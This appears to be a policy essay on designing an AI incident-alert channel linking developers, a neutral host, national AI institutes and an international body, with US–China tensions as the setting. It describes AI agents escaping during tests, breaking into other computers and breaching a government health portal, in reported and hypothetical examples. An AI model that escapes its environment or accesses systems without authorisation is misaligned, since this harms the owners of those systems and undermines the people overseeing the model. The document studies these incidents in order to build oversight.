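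Experts also disagree about when one government should alert the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A bilateral channel would also leave out other countries. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and under Triolo's test neither the US nor China would have had to tell the other.

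Both governments would first have to learn of the incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that neither country's developers now provide the information the channel would need. In the United States, no federal law requires them to. China's government has wide powers over technology companies but splits those powers among several agencies. A Slovene version of the article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of China's best technical specialists work at private research institutes, which can't require companies to open their models or internal logs.

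### A link in four steps

A company's warning could reach an international body through a neutral host and a national institute. Suppose a developer in California finds that its agents escaped during a test through an unknown flaw in widely used server software and broke into a university's computers in Japan.

The developer first sends the host a report that describes the flaw, names the countries the agents reached, and states whether the attack is continuing. To comply with antitrust law, the report leaves out the model's scores and planned release date. The most likely failure is that the developer never sends a report, because it hasn't checked its logs or prefers to keep quiet. Regular log reviews would help with the first problem, and a legal duty to report break-ins would help with the second. A developer might also send a false or exaggerated report, especially about a competitor's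 model. The host can ask for evidence, such as logs or a working prompt, and require the developer to separate what it saw from what it suspects.

Next, the host removes the company's identity. Deleting the name isn't enough if only one developer has a model that can find such flaws, because competitors will guess who sent the report. The host can describe the sender more vaguely, but the university won't know it needs to secure its computers if the warning mentions only "a server in East Asia". The host therefore has to give victims the full details separately and immediately.

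The host would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold jailbreaks and attack methods from several companies. It could leave the dangerous files on the senders' computers and store only descriptions. Returning the sender's name, as NASA does, protects against subpoenas too, since the host can't hand over a name it no longer has. The host would need to ask questions for longer than NASA does, but it could give each sender a case number so the sender could answer anonymously. The Forum could do this work, but its members fund it and sit on its board, so foreign governments might not regard it as neutral. CERT/CC is more independent of the developers and has decades of experience with software flaws.

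CAISI, the American national institute, would then check the report. It could test whether other companies' agents can exploit the same flaw and ask intelligence agencies whether attackers already know about it. This is a lot to expect of an office with a budget of about $15 million a year. The British institute has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

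Secrecy could also stop an alert at this stage. An intelligence agency might want to keep the flaw for its own use, or lawyers might decide that sending the technical details abroad requires an export license. US export rules generally don't cover published information, but that exemption doesn't apply to an alert that has to stay private. The Commerce Department could approve in advance a standard alert that describes the danger and the defense but not the method of attack. The institute could also be required to forward each alert within 72 hours unless a senior official objected in writing. Congress could then ask how often officials had objected.

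Finally, the international body quickly alerts the national institutes that can act on a danger, stating how urgent it is and how sure the body is of its evidence. Less often, the body also releases counts of incidents by type, so that governments can see whether agents are escaping more often than before. Because small counts can still expose a company, the body could withhold any count based on fewer than five reports, or combine several quarters.

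A mistaken alert could frighten a government into blaming a rival for an attack that nobody ordered. The body can reduce this danger by following the CTBTO's practice of describing the evidence and letting governments draw the conclusions. Recipients also need staff who can interpret an alert. For this reason, the CTBTO helps its members build national data centers, and CTBTO (2026) reports two new ones in 2025. A country without an AI institute would need similar help.

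If each of these steps took two days, Japanese officials would hear about the break-in after eight days, while the CTBTO's members hear about a suspected nuclear test within hours. In an emergency, the developer should call the university directly, and the host should alert all the national institutes at once and do the detailed checks later.

### Rivals in the same system

All of the Forum's known members are American, and they use its exchange partly to catch Chinese companies copying their models. If an international body with Chinese members received the warnings they share, the suspected companies could learn which accounts the developers had noticed and replace them within a day. The test-ban system doesn't have this problem, because a country can't change a past seismic signal by seeing the data.

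China would have its own objections. It called the US agencies' accusations against six of its companies "groundless" (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) and would probably leave a safety body that kept repeating them. Chinese developers would also worry that reporting a dangerous capability might give the Commerce Department a reason to restrict their access to chips. The department tightened restrictions on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

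American leaders have little enthusiasm for a powerful international body either. VietNamNet reports that Trump said in September that a country so far ahead does not want to share its advances. VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. An alert about an escaped agent neither shares an advance nor regulates anyone, so the administration could accept a narrow channel for such alerts without abandoning these positions, though an international body with inspectors would be a very different proposal.

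The United States and China still have some dangers in common. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reports that Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that China had not realized how powerful its open-source models were. Bessent cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He has an interest in making Chinese models sound dangerous, but an open model that anyone can run without safeguards threatens people in both countries. Nuclear companies from hostile countries have exchanged safety information through WANO for decades, but Russian and American operators rarely compete for the same customers, while AI developers do so every day.

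The easiest solution is to keep distillation out of any channel that includes China. That channel could cover escaped agents, attacks on critical infrastructure, and jailbreaks that help people build weapons of mass destruction. American developers could continue to share signs of distillation among themselves and with allied governments. Some mistrust would remain, because each side would still decide what to tell the other. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

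A company accused of copying models can still be a useful partner on safety. Z.ai is among the six companies that US agencies accuse of copying American models. According to Delo, it is also working with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, on a framework that sorts open models by how safely developers can release them. Developers would release the safest models in full, release others in stages, and hold the most dangerous for review. If American developers refused all contact with the accused companies, they could not warn one of them that a model it was about to release could help someone build a biological weapon.

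### Would a link make companies share less?

The case for a link is that many developers and governments now receive no warning. A jailbreak that a Frontier Model Forum member finds in its own model may work on models from France, South Korea or China, whose developers are not in the exchange. Most governments have no agreement with any developer and learn of incidents from the press. An international body could also connect events that look minor in each country, such as three small break-ins that all began with the same flaw. The Forum is open to some links, and its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to build further channels to governments "as needed" and to help its exchange work alongside incident-reporting systems.

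The argument against a link is that companies may tell one another less. The Frontier Model Forum expects this if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties, and an international link would add readers, possible leaks and governments that might act on what they read. Developers have already seen Fable 5 shut down after a competitor talked to officials. In the earlier example with six equal companies, sharing lasts only while the sender of a warning loses no more than 4 by sending it, so a link that raised this loss from 3.5 to 4.5 would end the exchange. Governments would then receive nothing from it, and developers would stop getting the warnings they get now.

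Aviation and nuclear power suggest that this outcome is avoidable. Pilots and nuclear operators continue to report their mistakes even though some of the lessons are shared internationally, because most of the raw records are not shared and honest reports seldom lead to punishment. But both industries also have mandatory reporting of serious accidents, and regulators who can inspect an aircraft or a reactor without an invitation. A reporting system for AI that copied only the confidentiality would protect companies without giving governments a reliable way to learn of serious incidents.

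The two kinds of information should therefore take separate routes. Governments could pass on serious incidents from the reports that laws already require, after removing trade secrets. The Forum's exchange could contribute jailbreak techniques and lessons from near misses, but only if the sender agreed. Companies would then have little new reason to withhold information, and an international body would not have to depend on their goodwill to learn of the worst cases. It would still miss anything the reporting laws don't cover, which currently includes most of the break-ins of 2026.

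The companies and a few allied institutes could try this link for a year before any treaty existed. They would need to define failure in advance, such as a sharp fall in the number of useful warnings members send one another. The Forum would have to start counting those warnings before the trial began to be able to tell whether the link had made companies share less.
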